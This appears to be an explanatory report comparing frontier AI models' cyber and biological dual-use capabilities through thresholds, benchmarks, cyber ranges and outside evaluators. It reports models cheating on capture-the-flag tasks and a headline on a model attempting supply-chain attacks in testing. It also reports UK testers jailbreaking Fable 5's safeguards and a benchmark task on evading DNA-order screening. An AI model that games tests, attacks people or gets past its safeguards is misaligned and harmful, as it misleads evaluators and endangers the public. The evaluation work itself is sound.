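# Comparing the Dual-Use Capabilities of Frontier AI Models, and What Independent Evaluation Adds Before Regulators Act

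## What is being compared, and for which decisions

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, analyse data and answer technical questions. Some of these abilities are dual-use capabilities, meaning that they can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Governments and AI companies watch dual-use capabilities most closely in cybersecurity and biology, where the harm could be very large. They often describe the danger by saying that one model can do more than another on a dangerous task, or less, or the same. The meaning of such a cross-model comparison depends on how the capability is measured and which version of each model the speaker has in mind.

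An engineer who finds a flaw in a web browser can repair it, but an attacker can use it to write an exploit, a program that makes the browser run the attacker's code. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the US company Anthropic, found a series of crashes in version 147 of Firefox, which version 148 fixed. Anthropic then worked with Mozilla, the browser's maker, to turn the crashes into a test of whether later models could write exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%, in a test copy that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. The abilities to find and exploit flaws do not always improve together, as Anthropic reported that its later model Claude Opus 5 was better at finding flaws but still far behind Mythos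 5 at exploiting them.

The biological counterpart is troubleshooting a laboratory protocol, the written procedure for an experiment. Experiments fail for reasons that the procedure does not mention, and an experienced colleague can often say why. A model that can do this saves time for a student growing harmless cells, and could also help somebody trying to grow a pathogen. Anthropic lists protocol troubleshooting among the life-science capabilities of its new model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, includes virology troubleshooting questions among the tests for specialist knowledge whose absence now holds attackers back.

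The same request can therefore come from a professional or an attacker, as Anthropic pointed out when it launched the two models, and its wording may not reveal its purpose. This is why developers rely on safeguards: refusals, classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers), access limits and monitoring. The same ambiguity leads these safeguards to block a good deal of harmless work.

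### Three yardsticks

To call a model dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, an evaluator needs to compare it with a fixed threshold, the performance of human experts, or other models.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic also uses two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known techniques but still needs human input to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations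 on its own and develops new offensive methods.

One advantage of a threshold is that it does not move when a competitor releases a better model. But its quality depends on who sets it, and so far developers have mostly set their own. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that governments should have a significant part in setting thresholds, and that evaluators should define in advance which test results count as crossing one.

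Comparing models with human experts makes the models' scores easier to interpret. If a novice with a model's help still performs well below a trained virologist on the key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that an important obstacle remains. This reasoning assumes, as the Frontier Model Forum states explicitly, that risk becomes unacceptable only when ability comes near expert level. The human baseline also depends on the test's design, because people do better or worse depending on how long they have, whether they may use the internet and whether they are paid to try hard.

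One of Anthropic's exercises illustrates the appeal and limits of this yardstick. The company paired each of six biologists with doctorates with an expert in using language models, and asked the pairs to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease with Mythos 5's help. Three pairs included a plant-disease specialist. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. This suggests that the model narrowed a gap in expertise, though the sample was very small. Because every pair had the model, the exercise cannot show how the specialists would have done without it.

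Comparison with other models takes the fewest resources of these methods, because a developer can often do it with automated tests. The Frontier Model Forum calls it a relative capability assessment and describes two ways a developer can use it to conclude that a new model is safe. Either the new model is less capable than one the developer already considers safe without safeguards, or it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards have made safe and will have similar safeguards. Both arguments depend on an earlier judgement about the reference model, so a mistake in that judgement carries over to every model that developers later compare with it. The Forum also warns that the inference is weaker near a threshold, where a small gain in a test score may correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability.

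Comparing a model with its rivals can lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on some test, and three companies sell models that score 60, 70 and 80. The company with the weakest model can truthfully say that its rivals' models are more capable, but its own model is still above the threshold. A similar case arose within Anthropic's own range of models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5 and had weaker cyber abilities. It still gave Opus 5 the protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons.

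The disagreement can also go the other way. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower of its two risk tiers, but described it as the strongest model in cybersecurity it had ever evaluated. Anthropic added further safeguards because of the test results, although the tier alone would suggest a fairly relaxed release.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold in biology, though a reader who saw only the comparison with experts might well have expected otherwise. The company called the crop-disease exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability, and two expert reviewers in other tests rated the model as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic decided against CB-2 because the model remained weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors, but conceded that the call was much less clear than for earlier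 models.

Models may rank in a different order depending on the task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested early checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. It found the model broadly similar to its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. On a range that imitates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in none. UK AISI drew no strong conclusion from that result, and the final version of Mythos 5 might have done better. Still, calling a model "most capable in cybersecurity" summarizes many tasks and can hide one on which an older model does better.

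### Three objects of comparison

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both have the same weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. It offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Anyone who compares "Anthropic's new model" with a rival's has to choose between at least three things: the underlying model, the model with its safeguards, and the capabilities that a particular jailbreak unlocks.

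The underlying model determines what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a trusted partner could do with full access. Anthropic therefore ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. One of these tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a complete exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. On average, Mythos 5 achieved 78% of the intermediate goals, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

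Anthropic concluded that, with safeguards in place, Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so it published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5 in the system card. A monitor reads Fable 5's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier, which can block them. In Anthropic's consumer applications, Opus 4.8 then answers instead. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

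The conclusion is reasonable for a user who doesn't try to get around the safeguards, and the tests behind it involved no such attempt. The fallback greatly reduces what a user can get, but it still leaves them with a capable model. Axios wrote that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives, yet that model outperformed GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that Fable 5's classifiers were set to block as a safety margin. A jailbreak can also yield more with further effort. Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers had a method that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about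 cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, though they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. An early finding of this sort establishes the minimum that attackers can obtain but gives little indication of the maximum.

Distinguishing these objects shows how statements that seem contradictory could all be true. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, that Fable 5 offers no unique offensive capability, and that a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards had unlocked nothing that weaker models, including competitors', could not do. The first claim concerns the underlying model, the second the safeguarded product, and the third a single jailbreak, so evidence for one does not support the others. For example, showing that rival models can match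 what a bypass produced does not establish how they compare with Mythos 5.

Of these, the safeguarded product changes the most. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifiers within weeks of its launch. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards intact. A comparison that omits the date and configuration may describe a product no longer on sale.

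### Who tests and who decides

Developers build the models, run most of the tests and publish the results in system cards. An independent evaluator tests a model but is neither its developer nor a competitor. UK AISI is the most prominent government example. It considers the science of evaluation too young to certify a model as safe. It also depends on companies for early access to models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not receive the two companies' new models.

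Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that changed its name to CAISSI in 2026. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the centre had $10 million in annual funding, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, that it had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The framework is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the government had not made it public.

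Private evaluators work by agreement with developers. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised deep access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments mostly concern whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they did not, so this access alone will not rank companies' models by cyber or biological capability.

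Regulators are the public authorities that can restrict a model whether or not its developer agrees. For example, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and lifted them before the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The department also houses the American evaluator.

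Developers and governments use comparisons between models to make several kinds of decision. A developer may release a new model after light testing because it scores consistently below one already on the market, or limit access to a model because it is far ahead of its predecessors. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders for the second reason, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier frontier models. Comparisons can also lead a developer to add safeguards, as with Opus 5. A government may order a company to restrict or withdraw a model because it believes the model has marginal capability, meaning that it offers attackers something they cannot get from the tools and models they can already obtain.

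Some regulatory mistakes are harder to correct than others. If a government wrongly restricts a model that runs on its developer's servers, defenders and other customers lose a tool until the government reverses the order. If it wrongly fails to restrict the model, it can still do so later, though perhaps after an attack. Restricting an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, achieves little after release, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

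A government considering such an order will seldom have a trusted body's results on every measure for everything it wants to compare. It may have a developer's account of its own model, a competitor's report of one jailbreak and a few days of independent testing. How much must it know, and from whom, before it acts against one model and not another?

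## How cyber capabilities are measured across models

Evaluators measure a model's cyber capability by giving it tools and a target and recording how far it gets. The task may be to find one flaw in one program or to take over a company's network. In every test, the model runs in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. It also has a limit on tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. Long tasks are more like real attacks but cost more to build and run, so evaluators have few of them. In spring 2026, UK AISI had 95 short tasks and two simulated networks.

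### Capture-the-flag suites

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to read the flag. Scoring takes no judgement, because the evaluator only checks whether the model returned the right string. UK AISI runs each task several times and averages the success rates at each of four difficulty levels. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* explains that the levels correspond to human experience. The lowest suits someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks suit people with one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks those with three to ten, and expert tasks those with more than ten.

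The harder tasks, which the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build, include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on encryption and exploits for several kinds of memory error. In spring 2026 UK AISI used the suite to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview. On expert tasks GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both were well ahead of the earlier GPT-5.4, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 48.6%. The difference between the top two models is within the margin of error, so the test does not show which of them was better.

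The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 means little, because Mythos Preview's own two published scores are further apart. In April the AI Security Institute had put the model's success rate on expert tasks at 73%, which would place it ahead of GPT-5.5.

The Decoder nevertheless concluded from the tie that Anthropic may not have needed to limit Mythos Preview to a small group, since OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public. But equal scores are just as consistent with the view that OpenAI should have restricted GPT-5.5. Deciding which company was right requires judging how much capability is too much and how well the public model's safeguards work.

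Models also quickly become too capable for these suites. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the practitioner tasks, and the basic tasks no longer distinguished between frontier models. Capturing a flag also does not always show that a model has the skill being tested, because the model may have taken a shortcut. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even without cheating, a solved task demonstrates one skill in isolation, whereas an attacker usually has to combine many.

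### Exploit-development benchmarks

An exploit-development benchmark gives the model a known flaw and tests whether it can turn that flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is the set of 41 Chrome flaws that Anthropic also used to test Mythos 5, and it covers only flaws from after 2023. Its intermediate goals follow the stages of an attack. The model first has to reach the vulnerable code and make it crash. It then tries to read and write the program's memory at will, control the order in which the program executes its instructions, and finally run any code it chooses. This last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports 16 graded capabilities between the first stage and the last.

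In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench to jointly test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. The leading US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, scored 24.4%. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

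Kimi K3's average score was a little under half that of its American rivals, but it never achieved code execution in the test, the ability that an attacker without expert help would need most. A skilled attacker might be able to finish an exploit that the model had left half done, but a novice probably could not. Because the test had no human participants, it cannot show how much the partial progress would help either.

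UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The scores therefore compare the underlying models. The gap between the publicly available products was probably smaller, since the US companies' safeguards would have blocked some of this work.

ExploitBench did not distinguish the leading models for long. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on the public benchmark in September 2026. Astra scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or Astra may have learned about the older ones during training, since security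 researchers often publish detailed accounts of flaws after they are fixed. We cannot tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right, but a model with a perfect score on ExploitBench can still fail often on recent flaws.

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether models can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra clearly led in the three lower categories, succeeding on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so either the samples were too small to rank the categories reliably or the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

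Irregular also tested Kimi K3 on FrontierCyber, which gives a partial check on the government result. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model made some progress but produced no verified solutions, which agrees with the finding that it could not complete exploits. In long attack scenarios, however, Irregular found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable than the open-weight models it had tested before.

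### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine separate skills into an attack. The Last Ones, a range built by UK AISI, imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from one computer to the next and reach a protected database. The designers divided this route into 32 steps and estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. They record how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end. In most published comparisons, each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

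Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 was the second. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and a higher count for GPT-5.5. The joint test of Kimi K3 followed in July.

| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | AI Security Institute, April |
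| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | AI Security Institute, April |
| GPT-5.5, first report | About 22 | 2 of 10 | The Decoder, spring |
| GPT-5.5, later report | – | 3 of 10 | AISI, May |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | AISI, May |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – | CAISI, July |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | CAISI, July |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | CAISI, July |

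In the first reports, the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differed by one attempt, while those for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview differed by three. A comparison of the two models in the spring could therefore have shown either a near tie or a clear lead for Anthropic, depending on the checkpoint.

The average number of steps a model completes does not show how often it finishes the whole attack. Kimi K3 got about halfway on average and finished in one of ten attempts. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one complete attack (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The true chance per attempt could be well above or below 10%, since the estimate comes from only ten attempts. Repeated attempts are also much easier on the range than in a company with a security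 team, because the range does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

A low step count is also hard to interpret. A model may stop because it lacks the technical skill for the next step or because it can no longer keep track of a long plan, and UK AISI notes that step counts alone don't show which. The institute had a similar problem with Cooling Tower, its seven-step range for industrial control systems. In the first tests, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so their failure revealed little about whether they could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was later the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

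The designers of both ranges deliberately built in a route to the goal, and neither range has active defenders. The AI Security Institute concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Evaluators also can't use a range without defences to compare how well two models avoid detection, which would matter a good deal to a company with a security team.

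### Time horizons

Puzzles are scored in flags and ranges in steps, so their scores can't be compared directly. Time horizons put tasks on a common scale by using the time a human expert would take. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to estimate the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes, which means it would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that they resemble the tasks in the suite.

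The institute fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time. UK AISI estimated d at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Removing any one model from the February data keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on one unusual release. UK AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the research organisation METR's results for software engineering.

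This makes time horizons useful for tracking progress, but evaluators could not use them to rank the leading models in spring 2026. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute lifted its token limit. To calculate a horizon, an evaluator has to see where a model begins to fail, and these tasks were too short to show this. Both models were clearly above the earlier trend, but it was impossible to say precisely how far above.

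The results also depend on the token budget. UK AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. UK AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, so the doubling time partly depends on the evaluator's choice of budget.

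Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a model. Models fail at some tasks that experts finish quickly, and they easily complete others that experts find hard. Two models with the same time horizon may therefore succeed on different tasks.

### Ratings that pool many tasks

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one cyber rating for each model. Its method draws on item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing that places a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. The difference between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. This makes it possible to compare candidates who took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to establish how hard the questions are.

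On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The Elo ratings used in chess have the same property: a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score equivalent to odds of ten to one. A simple formula of this kind gives the probability p that a model with rating R solves a task of difficulty D:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

The task takes the place of the chess opponent. If R equals D, the model succeeds half the time. If R is 400 points higher, the odds are ten to one and the model succeeds about 91% of the time. CAISI describes its approach as inspired by item response theory, so its full statistical model may have more terms, but readers can use the 400-point rule to interpret distances on its chart.

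The same gap in points can correspond to very different gaps in success rates. With 400 extra points, a model that succeeds on 9% of attempts at a task would succeed on 50%, but one that already succeeds on 99% would reach only 99.9%. The first improvement could matter a great deal to an attacker, who would hardly notice the second.

On ExploitBench, such a rating depends heavily on how success is defined. Treating the averages of 32.2% and 76.2% as ordinary success rates gives odds of about 0.47 for Kimi K3 and 3.2 for the leading US models. The ratio is nearly seven, which corresponds to roughly 330 points. This is a rough conversion, not CAISI's own estimate. If only arbitrary code execution counts as success, Kimi K3's observed odds are zero and the same calculation gives no finite gap. A perfect score also gives no finite rating, so GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench result could establish only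 a minimum.

CAISI also calculated Kimi K3's rating from ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run. The other models' ratings included tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval to reflect the small number of tasks, but a wider interval cannot correct for the possibility that the model is unusually weak at writing browser exploits and better at something else. Given Kimi K3's results in Irregular's long attack scenarios, this may be the case. The rating is therefore safer to use as a summary of the joint test than as a general measure of how dangerous Kimi K3 is.

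### How far open-weight models lag behind

The gap between open-weight models and closed models, which users can reach only through their developers' services, can also be expressed in months. UK AISI takes an open-weight model, finds the earlier closed model with the most similar results and counts the months between their releases. Defenders can use this lag to roughly estimate how long they have before a capability that companies now control becomes available to anyone.

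In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 of its short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but on the range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in cybersecurity. UK AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

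UK AISI acknowledges that its estimate for ranges is weaker, because it has few ranges and many short tasks. It also did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Kimi K3's lag behind the leading models depends on which score is used. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. But it also finished the range once, only a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. On arbitrary code execution, Kimi K3 had not yet matched the leading models. A government that wants to know when the public will have a particular capability should therefore use the test closest to that capability rather than an overall lag.

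Price also affects how useful an open-weight model is to an attacker. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek sometimes succeeded, rather than always stopping at the same point.

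The July estimate measures how long open-weight models took to match closed models from before April 2026. UK AISI warned that it does not predict whether they will match the larger jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was nevertheless using a lag of four to six months to forecast when open-weight models would catch up. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, expected open-weight models comparable with GPT-6 Astra to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This forecast assumes that open-weight developers can reproduce the latest advances about as quickly as earlier ones.

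### Zero Energy

By July 2026 four closed models and Kimi K3 had finished The Last Ones. UK AISI had already seen the need for harder ranges, and it spent five months building one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no planted route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC helped review the design and found no complete route.

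The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own Windows accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, internal traffic is encrypted or digitally signed, and software on the computers monitors for signs of an attack. The model starts from a computer with access to the network but has no login credentials. Its goal is to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that attackers can sometimes use in its place.

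UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, failed every time. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

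Both Astra models had a 100% success rate, so only time and cost could distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Speed also matters to an attacker, because a faster attack leaves defenders less time to respond.

How the models succeeded impressed the evaluators as much as how often they did. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The designers had not planted a route, so the models could not succeed merely by recognising a familiar weakness. This makes the result stronger evidence of independent problem-solving than a completed run of The Last Ones.

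But the starting position was easier than the designers intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the external computers. UK AISI calls this assumed compromise, meaning the attacker already has a foothold. So the result is evidence of what the Astra models can do once inside such a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could get in. The next version of the range will fix the mistake and test both starting positions.

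The defences were incomplete in other ways. No human or AI security team responded to the attack, and the evaluators had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well with the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The range also lacked the cloud services that most real organisations use, although many organisations also have old, neglected systems that would make attacks easier. Help Net Security reports that Haigh considered the result a significant step up, and thought it possible and perhaps likely that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He did not think the result proved that the models could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

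These limitations make the attack easier. But a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, so UK AISI regards them as a minimum. The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results describe the underlying models rather than the public versions.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares only OpenAI models, though the institute expected to test other laboratories' models in the future. The results support the claim that both Astra models are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking this kind of network. They don't show whether Astra is better than the latest models from Anthropic or Google, or whether those models could do the same, which would require running them on the range.

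## How biological capabilities are measured across models

Evaluators measure biological capabilities indirectly, by testing parts of the work of making a weapon, or harmless substitutes for it, and inferring the rest. A realistic test of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon would involve making one, whereas cyber evaluators can safely let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. In the cheapest biological tests, evaluators ask a model questions. In more demanding ones, they give it design tasks on a computer, have people use its help in a real laboratory, or have experts judge complete plans. Broadly, the later methods in this list give more direct evidence of the potential harm, but are slower and more expensive. Most comparisons between models therefore still rely on questions.

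### Questions about failed experiments

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed one of the most widely used question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions cover practical virology, especially why an experiment failed and how to fix it, and exclude openly hazardous material. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices with a language model's help scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

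The novices did much worse than the models alone. This may be partly because they used older models, but people also have to ask the right question and recognise a good answer. A model's VCT score is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with that model.

In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio a week's access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with its filter for biological content switched off. This led to one of the few public comparisons of several companies' models by an outside evaluator. The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the full VCT, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten every expert. The 52.0% record is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's range of 55% to 61%. SecureBio also scores models on a text-only part of the VCT, so figures for "the VCT" may refer to different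 sets of questions.

GPT-5.5 did less well on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It scored 53.2%, behind three earlier OpenAI models, the best of which, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 63.2%. But GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio excluded those from its score. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.2 Pro would fall to about 53% (0.84 × 63.2), and its lead over GPT-5.5 would shrink from ten points to less than three.

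Counting refusals as wrong answers understates what a cautious model knows, while leaving them out can overstate it if the model refuses the hardest questions. On SecureBio's test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 but answered fewer than one question in ten, so we can't tell which model knows more.

Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints. They found the scientific reasoning strong, and some of the experiments that the later checkpoint proposed closely matched an unpublished study. The checkpoints usually withheld practical detail on dangerous topics, which SecureBio thought would reduce their usefulness more for novices than for experienced researchers. Conversations like these can reveal abilities that a fixed set of questions misses, but they are hard to repeat for every new model,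 and two experts may ask different things and judge the answers differently.

### Design tasks for AI agents

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents, meaning they could run code and use other software tools. Its three tasks measure whether a model can complete a piece of work, not just answer questions. In Fragment Design, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, it tries to get a sequence past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. A program scores the results and gives partial credit.

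For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming experience. These experts had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Between nine and 13 of them provided results for each task. The table gives average scores in per cent, leaving out refused attempts.

| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
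|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 39 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71 (refused at least half) | Refused at least 90% | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 (refused at least half) | Refused all | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 (refused at least half) | Refused all | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | Refused all | 73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76 | 57 | 57 |
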